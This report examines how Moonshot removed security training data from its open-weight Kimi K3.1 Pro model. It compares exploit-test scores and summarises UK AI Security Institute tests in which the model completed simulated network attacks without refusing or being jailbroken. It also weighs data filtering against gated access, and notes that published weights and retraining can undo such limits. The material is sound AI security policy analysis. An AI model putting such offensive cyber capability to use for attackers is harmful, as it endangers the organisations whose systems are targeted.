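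### Taking the text out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest public case of a developer removing security data from a leading open-weight model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with far more post-training, much of it reinforcement learning on programming and office work. Moonshot put the model online on October 24, 2026, and the weights were available to download by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

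*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's disclosure that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming material.

The company then compared two versions of the model on its own test, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack in a controlled environment. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks. The published version failed twice as often but still solved 81.0%.

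Few developers publish this kind of comparison. This one would be more informative if Moonshot had also said how much data it removed and how it identified that data.

### Why so much ability remained

The timing of the removal probably explains part of the result. Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and removed security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model had apparently already seen security text in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's filter for medical text was also much less effective when it started partway through training.

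Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill. Finding a security flaw, like fixing a bug, requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and noticing where that differs from what its author intended. Moonshot left security exercises out of the new training, but it kept the data that teaches these skills and trained the model on much more of it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the published model still did better than Kimi K3 on the company's hacking test.

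A model cannot easily work out a medical fact it has never read, but it can run the code it writes, see what happens and try again. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit an ability, such as hacking, that is so closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot's figures suggest that filtering limits hacking ability only slightly, at least if the filtering starts late.

The test may understate the effect. With the hint and the source code, the model does less of the searching that a real attacker would have to do, and the removed data might have helped most with that searching. Scores near the top of a scale also leave little room for differences.

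### Outside tests

Before the release of K3.1 Pro, the evidence suggested that Chinese open-weight models were well behind American ones in cyberattack ability. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). These scores cannot be compared with those from Moonshot's own test.

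In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of the new model on three simulated company networks with defences such as live antivirus software. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Data Governance Signal, *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*). Kimi also succeeded once on a harder network, and neither model completed the hardest. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that the published Kimi can carry out long attacks despite the missing data.

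Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the institute did not have to modify or jailbreak it. A successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Moonshot had thus reduced the model's ability somewhat without giving it much tendency to refuse. The institute tested only the published version, so its results do not show how much better the unfiltered version would have done.

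Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" and that K3.1 Pro was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. The British results roughly fit that claim, since Mythos 5 dates from June. But Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved organisations and monitors its use. No open-weight model had reached this level before, so the release extended what people could do with an unsupervised model.

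### Keeping the data and controlling access

A company that hosts its own model can leave security text in the training data and restrict the finished product instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity, a category in its system for tracking severe risks. The safeguards apply in ChatGPT and in the service that gives other companies access to the model. The card's description of training-data filtering mentions personal details and harmful material such as sexual content involving minors, but not hacking.

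Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic pays for pretraining only once, and approved defenders get the model's full cybersecurity ability, which a single model trained on filtered data could not give them.

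This arrangement depends on the company approving the right people, detecting misuse and keeping the weights secret. It also excludes defenders who cannot get approval or whose rules forbid sending data to an outside company, and these are the users Cisco and the RedSage team had in mind.

### Who benefits and who loses

| Approach | Who benefits most | What is lost | Once the weights are public |
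|---|---|---|---|
| Adding security text | Defenders who need a small model on their own machines | Some general knowledge, and sometimes safety | Attackers can use the same model |
| Removing security text | People whose systems are easier targets for a more capable model | Some ability for defenders as well as attackers | The reduction lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Keeping the text and restricting access | Approved organisations | Full access for everyone else | The restrictions no longer work |

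Kassianik and colleagues defend adding the text by arguing that serious attackers can already afford to train their own models. This is a good argument for releasing a small model that mostly classifies and summarises threats, but a weaker one for releasing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could help attackers who lack the money or skill to build anything similar. Moonshot replies that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. Both effects are plausible, and test scores cannot show which is larger.

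Removing cybersecurity text makes a model less useful to defenders as well as attackers. The 9.5 points that Kimi lost on the exploit test also make it less useful to a company checking its own code. Governments face the same difficulty when they write rules. In October 2026, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that discover vulnerabilities, which defenders also use.

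For open-weight models, removal is the only one of these approaches that still limits a user who has the weights, but retraining could undo it. Cybersecurity text for retraining is easy to find because the Primus and RedSage teams have published their datasets to help defenders. However, retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters would take far more hardware than the small models in the biology experiments needed, and training on text about security may not make up for the practical exercises that Moonshot removed. An attacker would have little reason to retrain the model anyway, since the published version already solves 81% of the tasks.

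A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing open-weight models in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use a hosted version and improve the safeguards before releasing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for less than two weeks before it published the weights.
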